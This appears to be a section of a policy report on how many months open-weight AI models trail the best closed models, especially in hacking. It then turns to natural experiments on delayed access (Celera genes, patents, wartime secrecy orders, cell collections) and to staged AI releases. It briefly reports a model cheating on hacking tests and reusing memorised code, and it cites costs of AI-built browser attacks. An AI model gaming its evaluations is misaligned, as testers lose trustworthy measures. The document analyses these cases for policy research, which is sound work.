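For each day of that period, the group found the highest-scoring open-weight model available and the last date on which the world's best model had scored no higher. The day's lag is the time since that date, and the published figure is the average over all 148 days.

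For example, Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.6, released with open weights on 20 April 2026, scored 151.6. OpenAI's GPT-5 had scored 150.0, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro raised the frontier to 153.5 on 18 November 2025. If only these three models are counted, Kimi K2.6 would last have been level with the best on 17 November, so its lag at release was 154 days, or about five months. The lag would grow by a day for every day without a better open model.

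GPT-5 came out on 7 August 2025, and an open model took eight and a half months to match it. Counting from a particular model's release fits a release rule more closely, because the delay under such a rule also starts when one particular model goes on sale. Epoch's method gives a shorter lag because it counts from the day before a better closed model appeared.

Index scores are also uncertain. Epoch recalculates them many times from random samples of the test results, and treats an open model as level with a closed one if the open model scores higher in at least 5% of the recalculations. Under a stricter rule that required the open model's best estimate to be higher than the closed model's, the average lag for 2026 would be six months instead of four.

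The average difference in score was 8 points, about the same as the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released eight and a half months apart. Four months is therefore probably near the low end of the estimates the same data could support.

### Results from government testers

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US standards agency NIST, estimates a longer lag. In May 2026 it estimated that DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese open-weight model released in April, was about eight months behind the leading American models.

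CAISI borrowed its method from school examinations. It treats each model as a student with some level of ability and each task as a question with some level of difficulty, then finds the levels that best fit all the results. On its scale, 400 points multiply the odds of success by ten:

odds of solving a task = 10^((ability − difficulty)/400)

DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, so GPT-5.5's odds of solving any given task were about 14 times as high. If DeepSeek's model had an even chance of solving a task, GPT-5.5 would solve it about 93% of the time. GPT-5, then about eight months old, had the closest score to DeepSeek's among the leading American models.

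In July, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) reported a shorter lag for a newer Chinese model. GLM-5.2, released on 16 June, was about level overall with OpenAI's GPT-5.2 from the previous December, and about level in hacking with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 from February. The lag was therefore six months overall and a little over four months in hacking.

*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a comparison by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) also from July 2026, tests only hacking. AISI gave models five attempts at each of 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a website or breaking a cipher. GLM-5.2 again did about as well as Opus 4.6. AISI also tested models on "The Last Ones", a simulated company network that takes 32 steps to take over and would take a human expert about 20 hours. On that network, GLM-5.2 got only as far as Opus 4.5, which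 was nearly seven months older.

AISI estimated the lag at four to seven months, compared with six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. It gave the network result less weight because it had far fewer simulated networks than short tasks.

### GLM-5.3 and the newest figures

Z.AI launched GLM-5.3 in August 2026, and several groups tested its hacking skills. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) compared it with Claude Mythos Preview, which their employer, Anthropic, had announced in April. They concluded that GLM-5.3 was similarly strong at building complete attacks without human help. Kumari (2026), in *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus*, reported that in one test on flaws in the Chrome browser, GLM-5.3 succeeded in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview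 in 56. A difference that small could easily be chance. On this test, an open model caught up with Mythos Preview in about four months.

A wider set of tests gives a longer lag. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, used a version of Epoch's index that covers only hacking. On that index, GLM-5.3 was the best open-weight model and matched the level that closed models had reached six to seven months earlier. The security company Irregular tested GLM-5.3 on 13 realistic attack scenarios, and the model completed three of them at least once. Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026) reports that the first closed model in which Irregular saw this sort of progress was GPT-5.2, about eight months before GLM-5.3.

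Lyptus Research, a safety research firm, measured the length of hacking tasks that AI models can finish, based on how long a human expert would need. It estimates that open models trail the best closed models by about 5.7 months, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. The length of task that the best models can finish has also doubled every 5.7 months since 2024, so an open model can typically finish hacking tasks about half as long as the best closed model can.

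Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a test unrelated to hacking, in which models reason about the assembly of half-built IKEA furniture from photographs. Open-weight models were about seven months behind the frontier on this test.

| Study | Open models compared | Abilities tested | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | Best available, 2023–2025 | General index | 3 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Best available, January–May 2026 | General index | 4 months, or 6 by the stricter rule |
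| CAISI, May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Five fields, including hacking and mathematics | About 8 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | General ability; hacking | About 6 months; about 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Models from January–September 2025 | Hacking | 6–10 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro | Hacking | 4–7 months |
| Lyptus Research, 2026 | Open models | Length of hacking tasks | 5.7 months |
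| Epoch AI, September 2026 | Open-weight models | Furniture assembly | About 7 months |
| Barry, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | Hacking | 6–7 months |

### Why the figures disagree

The choice of tests can affect the measured lag more than anything else. DeepSeek's own results put V4 Pro about level with Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were roughly two months old, while CAISI estimated that V4 Pro was eight months behind the frontier. V4 Pro scored 90% to Opus 4.6's 91% on a public set of hard science questions, but 44% to 60% on a private test of rewriting programs in another language, which no developer could have practised on.

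Part of this probably comes from developers training towards well-known tests, which improves their models' results on those tests more than on unfamiliar work. Epoch AI thinks open-weight developers do this more aggressively. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 465*, suspected that Moonshot did it with Kimi K3 (Clark is a co-founder of Anthropic, which competes with Moonshot). But V4 Pro was also well behind on a public set of hacking puzzles, so test secrecy isn't the whole explanation. Open models may be weaker at long tasks that require planning.

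A model can also remember an answer without its developer intending it. Irregular asked GLM-5.3 to find flaws that testers had planted in open-source programs. In about 80% of the successful runs that Irregular examined, the model used code it remembered from training. Irregular has seen closed models do this too, so memory makes both open and closed models look better at finding flaws than they are, but it doesn't necessarily shrink the gap between them.

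Two tests of Moonshot's Kimi K3 gave very different results. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that when the model launched in July 2026, it ranked above Opus 4.8, Anthropic's flagship until the month before, on the general leaderboard run by the evaluation company Arena. A week later, UK AISI and CAISI published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, for which they asked the model to turn each of 41 browser flaws into an attack. Kimi K3 never managed to run arbitrary code on the target, while the best closed models did so for about 20 of the 41 flaws.

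Measuring how fast capabilities spread also requires deciding what counts as catching up. Kimi K3 completed "The Last Ones" in one of ten attempts, while the strongest publicly released closed models did so in six or seven. Open models reached the threshold in July 2026 if a single success is enough, but Kimi K3 had not reached it if a model must succeed in more than half of its attempts. The lower threshold is appropriate when the concern is patient attackers, who can try ten times.

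Testing conditions also affect the results, though less. CAISI found that GLM-5.2's mathematics scores were 5–10% lower without a prompt its developer recommended. AISI made no special effort to get the best performance from the open models, so it may have slightly overestimated their lag.

It is unclear whether the lag is shrinking. The lag AISI measured for hacking got shorter. CAISI's chart in May showed Chinese models falling further behind, while an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis showed a fairly steady gap, as The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* pointed out. The same article suggests CAISI may have a political agenda, though CAISI had committed to its tests before seeing the results. A single release can also change the estimated lag by months, as GLM-5.2 did, so a trend based on two or three models is weak evidence.

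### Stronger models that nobody can buy

Epoch AI notes that closed developers sometimes hold back their most capable models for safety, commercial or competitive reasons, and that its estimate may therefore understate the true gap. Comparisons rarely include unreleased models, such as the OpenAI research model behind the Hugging Face break-in.

Mythos Preview is a partial exception because Anthropic restricted it to selected users but government testers could try it. In CAISI's July results, it earned 57% of the available marks for building browser attacks. GPT-5.5, the best of the publicly available models in the comparison, earned 41%, and GLM-5.2 earned 21%. On the hacking puzzles, however, GPT-5.5 beat Mythos Preview by 71% to 66%.

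The same case gives a rough estimate of the bias. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April and put Fable 5 on general sale in June. If Fable 5 was about as good as Mythos Preview at building browser attacks, a study that counted only models on general sale would measure from June and find that GLM-5.3 caught up in two months, while a study that included restricted models would measure from April and find a lag of four months. Neither figure includes the time Anthropic had a working model before announcing it.

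A registry could reduce this uncertainty without holding any weights. If developers had to file each model's completion date and test scores, officials could measure the lag from that date. They would also learn how much warning they have, since a capability might exist inside a company for months before outsiders can test for it.

### Open models that learn from closed ones

Open models may catch up partly through distillation, in which a developer trains its model on the answers of a rival's closed model. The developer can't start distilling until it has access to the closed model, so releasing that model to customers later could also delay the open one.

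The effect of delaying a release depends on how much rival developers learn from the released model. Suppose a rule moves Alder's release to customers from 1 April to 1 July, and that without the rule an equally capable open-weight rival would come out on 1 November. If the rival's developer learned nothing from Alder, the rival still comes out on 1 November. The measured lag falls from seven months to four even though no developer has become faster, and the rule does not delay attackers who were waiting for open weights. If the rival depended entirely on Alder's answers, it comes out on 1 February instead, and those attackers wait three months longer. Most models presumably fall somewhere between these two cases.

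There does not seem to be a good estimate of where distillation helps. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain why Kimi K3 did so much worse at hacking than at other work. This could happen because closed services refuse many requests for attack code, so a model trained on their answers would learn plenty about ordinary programming and little about breaking in. But Moonshot may just have put less effort into hacking. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) says that Chinese developers have been fine-tuning open-weight models for hacking tasks, which would improve their models' hacking without any closed model's answers.

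The release of Mythos Preview is weak evidence that distillation from the best model isn't essential. Only selected users had access to Mythos Preview, and Fable 5 had been on sale for about two months when Z.AI launched GLM-5.3. However, Z.AI could have learned from other closed models, and nobody knows whether GLM-5.3 would have arrived sooner if Mythos Preview had gone on general sale in April.

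Only delaying the customer date could bring this benefit. If a rule holds back Alder's weights but lets the developer sell the service from 1 April, imitators can start collecting the model's answers that day.

### From download to use

The lag is measured up to the point when an equal model can be downloaded, but most people could not run one at home. To test GLM-5.2, even in a version compressed to 8 bits per parameter, CAISI rented servers with some of Nvidia's most powerful data-centre chips. In an August 2025 study listed by Epoch AI, models small enough to run on a home computer's graphics card matched the frontier within a year. Someone who won't rent a server or pay a hosting company may therefore wait several months longer than the headline lag.

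Serious attackers can rent hardware to run open models, and the prices are low. AISI compared the costs of closed and open models on short hacking tasks that both models in a pair solved every time. At the developers' advertised prices, Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task compared with $6.12 for GLM-5.2, and Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 compared with $0.28 for DeepSeek V4 Pro. A private server could cost more or less. But CAISI found that V4 Pro ranged from 53% cheaper to 41% more expensive than GPT-5.4 mini, a small closed model of similar ability, depending on the test.

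Developing real attacks costs more than answering test questions, but still not much. In an October 2026 study listed by Epoch AI, GLM-5.3 worked backwards from security fixes that the makers of Firefox had published but not yet sent to users. It produced working attacks on six releases for about $1,000 each. In an Anthropic experiment described by Kumari, the smaller GLM-5.3-Flash combined two known browser flaws into an attack in eight hours, using 20 minutes of a person's attention and $20.40 of computing.

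A larger token budget can also make up for an older model. Lyptus found that GPT-5.3 Codex, a closed OpenAI model, could handle hacking tasks of about 3.1 hours with a budget of two million tokens, and 10.5 hours with ten million. At the pace of progress Lyptus measured, a gain that large would otherwise take about ten months. If open models respond to larger budgets in the same way, an attacker using five times as many tokens could do with an older open model what a user with the smaller budget does with the newest closed one.

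There is little evidence on who uses open-weight models. The Decoder reports that the company behind Cursor, a popular programming tool, built its own coding model on a Chinese open-weight one. Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* mentions AI researchers who were still using GLM-5.2 weeks after its release, some of them on their employers' machines. These are examples of quick adoption by people with expertise and hardware, and they are little evidence of how quickly hospitals or small firms adopt models. Download counts wouldn't show who uses the models either, since one download may serve a thousand people or go unused.

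Attackers leave even less of a record, because nobody can monitor a model that runs on a private computer. In August 2026, researchers at the security company Dream found that someone had used open-source AI agents in an automated attack on Taiwan's government, Axios reported. One case can't show how common such attacks are, but it does show that some attackers are already using existing AI tools.

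### A mandated delay compared with the lag

Opening a weights archive gives the public a more capable model only if the archive's term is shorter than the catch-up lag. In the Alder example, the lag is seven months. If open developers keep pace, the best open model always matches closed models from seven months earlier. Alder goes on sale on 1 April of year 1, and the archive's term runs from that date.

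| Archive opens | Term | Without the archive, the best open model matches closed models from | What Alder's weights add |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 June, year 1 | 2 months | 1 November, year 0 | Move the open frontier forward by 5 months |
| 1 November, year 1 | 7 months | 1 April, year 1 | A second model at the same level |
| 1 April, year 2 | 12 months | 1 September, year 1 | A model 5 months behind the open frontier |
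| 1 April, year 3 | 24 months | 1 September, year 2 | A model 17 months behind the open frontier |

If hacking ability kept doubling every 5.7 months, open models would be able to handle tasks about eight times as long as Alder could after seventeen months. Few businesses or criminals would then want Alder for its abilities. The archive would mainly serve historians, researchers, and auditors checking the developer's claims in the system card.

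If the two-month archive covered every frontier model, open models would never be more than about two months behind the models on sale, however slow the open developers were. Researchers and companies that need their own copy would get access about five months earlier, as would attackers. Defenders would lose most of the head start that a defender-first window is supposed to give them. Open developers could also study and build on the released weights, which might speed up their next models.

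The conclusion about the two-year archive hardly depends on which study is right. Alder would be 21 months behind when the archive opened if the lag were three months, the shortest in the studies, and 14 months behind if it were ten months, the longest. The two-month archive would move the open frontier forward by one to eight months. For terms between three and ten months, whether opening the archive would change anything depends on which study is right, so officials choosing a term in that range would need to compare each model with what was available at the time.

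They would also have to compare particular abilities. Even if the average lag is seven months, open models can take much longer to acquire some skills, as Kimi K3's poor results on browser attacks suggest. After a year, Alder might still be better than any open model at one dangerous task.

Open developers may not keep pace either. Most of the leading ones are Chinese companies that publish weights by choice and can stop. Epoch's data already list Alibaba's Qwen3-Max and Qwen 3.6 Plus as available only through a service. If every open developer stopped publishing the day Alder went on sale, the best downloadable model would stay at the level of the previous September. Even after two years in the archive, Alder's weights would be seven months ahead of anything else the public could download. A long-term archive would then be the main source of open models, and opening it would carry risks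 that seem negligible while open developers keep publishing.

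## Natural experiments on delayed access to research and inventions

No archive of frontier models has opened yet, so nobody can directly measure what researchers would gain from one or lose by waiting for it. Economists have used natural experiments to measure the losses from delayed access in other fields. In these studies, an outside event, such as a new law, restricts access to some inventions but not to similar ones, and researchers compare what people did with each group.

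Most of these studies count citations, which are references in later papers or patents to earlier ones. A citation is a rough sign that someone built on the earlier work. Citation counts don't show whether anyone used the work to cause harm, which is a serious gap for AI.

### Genes that a company sequenced first

In the late 1990s two groups raced to sequence the human genome, or work out the order of the chemical units in human DNA. The publicly funded Human Genome Project had to post each result online within 24 hours. Celera, a private company, published an incomplete draft in 2001 and then stopped. By 2003 the public project had resequenced all of Celera's genes. Celera therefore controlled 1,682 genes, about 6% of the total, for up to two years before they became free for anyone to use.

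Anyone could view these genes on Celera's website, and academics could use them for non-commercial research. But users could not pass the data on, and anyone who wanted to sell a product based on a gene had to negotiate a licence. Drug companies reportedly paid $5 million to $15 million a year for access, although they knew the data would soon be free.

*Intellectual Property Rights and Innovation* (Williams, 2010) compared Celera's genes with 2,851 others that the public project sequenced in 2001. By 2009 scientists had published an average of 1.2 papers on each Celera gene and 2.1 on each of the others. Laboratories offered diagnostic tests based on 3.0% of the Celera genes and 5.4% of the others.

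Part of this gap existed because the public project had targeted medically important genes first. When Williams adjusted for how much scientists had already published on each gene, the gap in papers shrank from 0.88 to 0.33, or about 15% of the average for all genes. The gap in diagnostic tests shrank from 2.3 to 1.4 percentage points, nearly a quarter of the average. Across all her measures, she estimates a loss of roughly 20% to 30%.

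She also followed each gene over time. The number of papers on a Celera gene jumped in the first year after it became public and stayed higher. If scientists had done the work earlier and merely waited to publish it, the increase would have been brief.

Her last test says the most about the length of a delay. The public project released 1,047 of Celera's genes in 2002 and the other 635 in 2003, and earlier interest in a gene did not predict which group it fell into. Scientists were soon publishing at about the same rate on both groups. But they had linked fewer of the later genes to a trait or disease, and this gap was still there years after the restriction ended. The results fit a simple pattern in which the later group follows the same path one year behind. An extra year of restriction seems to have cost about a year of progress, which scientists never made up. (The gap between the groups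 was statistically clear in only some years, so this is less certain than the overall loss.)

The effect was surprisingly large for such a mild restriction. Williams suggests that companies were reluctant to spend money developing a test before negotiating with Celera, which would know that they had already paid for the research. They would also have had to reveal their idea to a company that made tests of its own. Even academics were unsure of the terms, and one scientist did not know whether she could share the data with her graduate students.

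The study does not show that the world would have been better off without Celera. Competition from the company may have made the public project finish sooner, which would have brought forward research on every gene. Some scientists may have worked on other genes instead of Celera's, and if so, total research fell by less than the estimates suggest.

Other evidence on restrictions in biological research is mixed. In a study Williams cites, citations to papers on genetically engineered mice rose by 20% to 40% after the chemical company DuPont's restrictions on the mice ended. But in 2019, Williams and Bhaven Sampat found that patents on human genes had no important effect on later research. The exact terms of a restriction may therefore matter more than whether someone owns the invention.

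### Patent applications that became public sooner

The US patent office used to keep an application secret until it granted the patent, which took about three and a half years on average. For applications filed from 29 November 2000, the American Inventors Protection Act moved publication to 18 months after filing, which was already the practice in most other countries. Before the law passed, 26 Nobel laureates warned the Senate in a letter that early publication would harm inventors and reduce the flow of inventions.

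Hegde, Herkenhoff and Zhu (2022), in *Patent Publication and Innovation*, tested this with 316,563 US applications, each of which had a "twin" at the European Patent Office for the same invention. Since the 1970s, the European office had published applications after 18 months, so the law changed the publication date of only the US twin. If an invention gained citations because it was a better idea, both twins should have gained them.

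After the change, citations to the US patents rose by 14.7% over the ten years after publication. The average wait for a first, third, fifth or seventh citation fell by 25% to 29%, though some of this drop must be automatic, since people can hardly cite an application before they can read it. Inventors also abandoned fewer applications, and near-identical patents became less alike, which suggests that fewer people were unknowingly working on the same thing.

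The twins allow a careful comparison, but because the European office had already published the same inventions, the study measures the effect of making public information easier for Americans to find. Revealing something truly secret could have a larger effect. The effect was indeed larger when Hegde and colleagues instead used Japanese twins, which few American inventors could read.

The evidence on investment is less secure because a company has no twin to compare it with. The law brought publication forward most for companies in fields where patents took longest to be granted. A company whose applications became public about 16 months sooner than another's raised its research spending by about 4% more. Hegde and colleagues compare this to raising the US tax credit for research from 20% to at least 26%. But the law took effect as the dot-com boom collapsed, which hit some technologies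 much harder than others. Hegde and colleagues put the average speed-up at about a year and a half in the 2023 journal version, compared with two years in the working paper.

Early publication also seems to have helped inventors find customers. *Patent Publication and the Market for Ideas* (Hegde and Luo, 2018) found that licensing deals in biomedicine were signed about 10 months sooner after the law took effect.

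None of this supports the Nobel laureates' fears, but inventors gave up little. They could still get a patent and later claim royalties from anyone who had used the invention between publication and grant. Those who cared most about secrecy could opt out if they did not seek patents abroad. The study is good evidence for publishing a description early while the owner keeps exclusive rights, but much weaker evidence about what happens when publication ends those rights, as releasing model weights largely would.

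### Inventions that the government kept secret

During the Second World War the US patent office ordered more than 11,000 patent applications into secrecy, about one in 25. The applications covered radar, codes, synthetic rubber and much else. While an order was in force, the inventor could not get the patent and risked two years in prison for telling anyone about the invention without permission. The inventor could offer the invention to the government and hope for payment later. In November 1945 the office lifted nearly all the orders at once, keeping fewer than 800, mostly on nuclear energy.

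Gross (2022), in *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation*, used that date to compare long and short periods of secrecy. Secrecy orders delayed patents by about two and a half years for applications from 1940, but caused no clear delay for those from 1945. Gross compared secret patents with ordinary ones from the same field and year, then checked whether the gap was wider for the early applications.

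Secret patents from 1945 were nearly 15% more likely to receive any later citation than secret patents from 1940, but only among inventors without a wartime research contract from the government. Most of the missing citations would have come from patents filed three or four years after the original, which means a generation of follow-up work was missing. The difference faded after that, so people had not forgotten the secret inventions.

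Gross found no such loss for government contractors. They could ask to show a secret invention to approved people, such as military suppliers, which may have kept the follow-up work going. They also had a customer for their inventions throughout the war. Gross could not determine from the study which of these protected them.

Secrecy also changed what companies worked on. Gross estimates that, relative to their prewar records, a company with half of its wartime applications in a field ordered secret was about 11 percentage points less likely to patent anything in that field in 1946–1950 than a company with a tenth ordered secret. The difference was still about 10 points in 1956–1960. Among companies with fewer than 20 prewar patents, the 1946–1950 difference was about 27 points, while large companies showed no clear effect. Some companies may have kept inventing but stopped patenting, though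 Gross thinks this is unlikely to be the main explanation because large companies would then have reacted more than small ones.

To study commercial use, he searched the product catalogues of DuPont, then the largest American chemical company, for 572 chemical terms that first appeared in the titles of wartime patents. About 10% of the terms from ordinary patents were in the catalogues. Almost none of the terms from secret patents appeared in the 1944 and 1946 editions, but by 1949 there was no significant difference between the two groups. Secrecy seems to have delayed these products by a few years at DuPont, though other companies may have sold something similar in the meantime.

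The orders did keep knowledge from spreading publicly. New technical terms from secret patents became more common in other patents and in books only from 1945. This is the only evidence in these studies that a restriction limited the spread of knowledge. It would not detect spying, because spies do not publish what they learn. Other wartime security rules may also have helped keep the knowledge from spreading.

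The study has other limitations. The patent office began printing citations only in 1947, so the main results miss the earliest follow-up work, though Gross got similar results by tracking new words instead. Officials also chose important inventions to keep secret, so Gross relies on the difference between early and late orders. Finally, an order took away the patent, the sales and the right to talk about the invention all at once, so the study cannot separate the effects of secrecy from those of being unable to profit.

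### Research materials in a public collection

The study that comes closest to testing an archive looks at biological resource centres, which keep living cells, microbes and DNA and supply them to other laboratories. The largest is the American Type Culture Collection (ATCC) in Virginia, which also accepts patent deposits under the Budapest Treaty. Biologists often need the original material to check or extend a published result, and they need to know that it is correctly labelled. From the 1960s to the 1990s, dozens of supposedly different cell lines turned out to be contaminated with cells from one woman, Henrietta Lacks, which misled cancer researchers.

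The benefit of a collection of research materials is hard to measure because scientists are more likely to deposit materials from important discoveries, which others would cite anyway. Furman and Stern (2011), in *Climbing atop the Shoulders of Giants*, avoided this problem by studying materials that moved to a new institution for reasons unrelated to the quality of the research. According to MIT News' *How research goes viral*, they compared 108 articles whose materials moved to ATCC from less accessible collections with 108 similar articles whose materials stayed as accessible as before.

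After the move, citations to the first group rose by 57% to 135%, depending on the method. The gain was 70% for articles in leading journals and 116% for those in lesser-known ones. Perhaps scientists already trusted the famous materials and could obtain them, while a public collection gave the obscure ones credibility they had lacked. Furman and Stern also roughly estimated that spending on such collections produces citations at about a tenth of the usual cost.

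This effect is several times larger than the effect of publishing patent applications earlier, although the two studies count different kinds of citation. The effect may be larger because a scientist who receives a cell line can start an experiment with it, while someone who reads a patent application still has to make the invention. Model weights are more like the cell line, and a system card is more like the application.

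The result also supports the checks on deposits described earlier. ATCC verifies the materials it supplies, so some of the gain probably came from verification. An archive might be much less useful to researchers if its keeper never tested whether the file it held was really Alder, the invented model from earlier sections.

But the study covers only 108 articles, and some of the extra citations may have come from scientists who found an article through the collection's catalogue. The materials also became available as soon as they arrived, so the study measures the benefit of opening a collection rather than the harm of keeping one sealed. Because it followed materials that moved from one collection to another, it cannot show how a company would react to a law requiring it to hand over its main product.

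### Software that becomes free after a fixed term

Some software companies sell a program under a restrictive licence and promise that each version will become open source after a set time. They do this voluntarily, whereas a weights archive would require AI developers to do it. Schoen, Vasile and Fogel (2024), in *Delayed Open Source Publication*, surveyed the practice for the Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open source. The survey collects cases without a control group, so it can show what companies choose but not what the delay causes. Sentry, a software company that uses such a licence, helped fund the survey.

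The most common of these licences is the Business Source License, which the database company MariaDB introduced in 2016. Anyone can read and change the code from the first day, but by default nobody can use it in production without paying. Many companies relax this and forbid only services that compete with their own. The restriction on each version ends on a date set in advance. Newer versions have later dates, so the newest unrestricted version is always a few years old.

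Schoen and colleagues list 16 well-known projects that used the licence by the end of 2023.

| Term | Projects |
|---|---|
| 2 years | 1 |
| 3 years | 4 |
| 4 years | 8 |
| 5 years | 1 |
| Set by calendar year, in the fourth or fifth year | 2 |

Most of the 16 are database systems, and 12 of them adopted the licence in 2020 or later or started out with it. Schoen and colleagues describe its use as growing rapidly. Sixteen projects are still a tiny share of all software, and there is no count of the companies that considered the licence and rejected it. In November 2023 Sentry replaced it with its own licence, which has a two-year term.

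Several software makers that once delayed their open-source releases have dropped the delay. Ghostscript, a program that prepares documents for printing, used to become open source about a year after each commercial release. In 2006 its owner began releasing each version under a paid licence and an open-source licence at the same time. The open-source licence requires anyone who distributes a product built on the code to share the product's code too, and many companies would rather pay. The owner had found that the year's delay made little difference to whether they paid. The makers of Qt, a toolkit for building programs with windows and buttons, promised open-source versions within 12 months of each commercial one, but now release both together.

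There is little evidence on how many people use a version once it becomes free, but reactions to the restrictions are easier to observe. In August 2023 HashiCorp moved Terraform, a popular tool for managing cloud computers, from an open-source licence to one that makes each version open source only after four years. Users complained that they had built their businesses on free software and could not tell which uses HashiCorp would count as competition. They soon copied the last open version and continued it as a separate project, OpenTofu, with several corporate sponsors and the support of the Linux Foundation. Most similar breakaway projects seem to have attracted far less support, and HashiCorp still receives some code from outsiders.

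This suggests that users object more to losing existing access than to a delay announced at the start. Users would therefore react differently to a rule that opened Alder's weights after a year than to a rule that stopped open-weight developers from publishing at launch, even if both produced a one-year delay.

### The length of a delay when models age in months

The Celera study is the only one that isolates the effect of a single extra year of delay, and it provides no evidence that a fairly short delay is harmless. But genes do not become obsolete, so scientists who started a year late could still make the same discoveries, and these were as useful as before. A patent lasts 20 years from filing, so 18 months of secrecy is only 7.5% of that time. Even a four-year term can suit a database that customers keep for a decade.

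AI models have a much shorter useful life. If Alder's weights stay sealed for a year, people who only need a model of that ability can use the open-weight rival once it catches up after seven months, but researchers studying why Alder misled its testers have to wait the full year. By then most customers may have moved to Alder's successor, so the findings would come too late to protect them.

Delay therefore probably does less harm to general research than it did in the Celera study, because there are substitutes, and more harm to research on a particular model, because its findings lose value so quickly. These studies don't measure how large either difference is, and they don't test differences in delay of only a few months, which matter most for AI. A three-month delay might do a quarter of the harm of a year's delay, or almost none if researchers have other work to do while they wait.

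Software companies' choice of a three- or four-year delay is a poor guide, since it mainly reflects how long a seller wants protection. An older method, which makes each version open source when the next one is released, fits AI better. The wait then shortens automatically when progress speeds up. But the developer controls the date, and could delay it by calling each new model an update.

### Conditions of access

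The studies are more informative about what people can do during a delay than about how long it should last. Each one examines a situation that resembles a different part of Alder's release.

| Case | What outsiders could do during the restriction | Closest equivalent for Alder |
|---|---|---|
| Celera's genes | View the data and do non-commercial research | Sealed weights that researchers can use on restrictive terms |
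| US patent applications before the law | Nothing, unless another country had published the invention | A system card that comes out late |
| Wartime secrecy orders | Nothing without official permission, and the owner could rarely sell | A postponed customer date |
| Materials outside ATCC | Obtain them from a less accessible collection | Weights that only the developer holds |
| Business Source License | Read and change the code, but not run a business on it | Public weights with a ban on competing services |

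The Celera case suggests a risk in how the sealed archive gives vetted researchers early access. Many may stay away if the terms are vague or if they have to reveal their plans to a developer that might compete with them. It would be better for the keeper to approve projects under one standard agreement that spells out what researchers can share and publish.

The patent study supports publishing descriptions early. A developer could publish a detailed system card when customers get access and withhold the weights for another year. Researchers would get part of the benefit at much lower risk, though a description detailed enough to help them might also help rivals.

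The evidence from wartime secrecy is more relevant to delaying the customer date than the download date. If a rule holds back only Alder's weights, the developer can still earn money from the service. A rule that stops all sales for months is closer to a secrecy order, and Gross's results suggest that it would most harm small developers with few other products. The harm might still be much smaller than in wartime, because a developer could plan around a known date, whereas the wartime orders were indefinite.

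The Business Source License is the hardest of these examples to apply to a dangerous model. It works because a business that breaks the terms can expect a lawsuit. A criminal who downloads Alder's weights would ignore the licence, so such terms can protect a developer's income but do little to prevent misuse. To prevent misuse, the keeper has to control who gets the weights.

Even vetting can fail. In 1995 an Ohio man named Larry Wayne Harris ordered plague bacteria from ATCC using the letterhead of a laboratory he had made up, and ATCC sent them. The authorities recovered the vials, and the US government then tightened the rules for shipping dangerous organisms. If Harris had obtained model weights instead, nobody could have been sure of recovering every copy. Vetted researchers should therefore work with a dangerous model on the keeper's computers, even though this would be less convenient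 than the open supply of materials that Furman and Stern studied.

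## AI releases that were staged, restricted or delayed

AI developers and governments have held back several finished models, and these cases resemble a release rule more closely than cases involving genes or patents do. But none of them had a comparison group, so it is much harder to tell what each delay caused than what happened during it.

### GPT-2 in 2019

On 14 February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters, but published only a small version with 124 million because it feared that people would use the full model to produce fake news, spam and impersonations. It released a version with 355 million parameters in May, one with 774 million in August and the full model on 5 November, nearly nine months after the announcement. Before the full release, it gave a few outside research groups access to the full model.

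Other people built their own versions of GPT-2 before OpenAI released the full model. In June, Connor Leahy, a student in Munich, said that he had built one. He decided against publishing it after talking with OpenAI, and it turned out to be weaker than the original. On 22 August, two recent graduates of Brown University, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, published a model of the same size and similar ability, which they had trained with about $50,000 worth of cloud computing. Anyone who wanted a model like GPT-2 therefore waited about six months instead of nine.

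*Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019) describes what OpenAI learned from releasing GPT-2 in stages. Researchers at Cornell University had asked people to rate the credibility of text from each version out of 10. The full model scored 6.91 and the 774-million-parameter version 6.72, so withholding the full model was providing very little protection. Another group showed that fine-tuning on extremist writing made the model produce extremist propaganda. OpenAI's detector recognised about 95% of the full model's text, a rate OpenAI considered too low to rely on alone.

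OpenAI found no strong evidence of misuse during the nine months of GPT-2's staged release. The staging may have prevented misuse, or GPT-2 may not have been much use to propagandists, who could already write their own material. No obvious wave of GPT-2 propaganda followed the full release, which makes the second explanation more likely.

### Claude Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it considered better than all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws (Anthropic, 2026). Under an arrangement called Project Glasswing, it gave the model to about 50 organisations that build or maintain important software, including Apple, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation. It did not sell the model to anyone else, because it thought no company yet had safeguards strong enough to prevent serious misuse.

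Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced on 2 June that about 150 more organisations would join the project. A week later, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a Mythos-level model for general use with safeguards against hacking and dangerous biology. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) noted how quickly the company had moved from a handful of users to everyone. The first group of defenders had a nine-week head start over ordinary customers, and the second had one week at most. Selected partners kept an advantage after the release because they could use Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model as Fable 5 with fewer safeguards.

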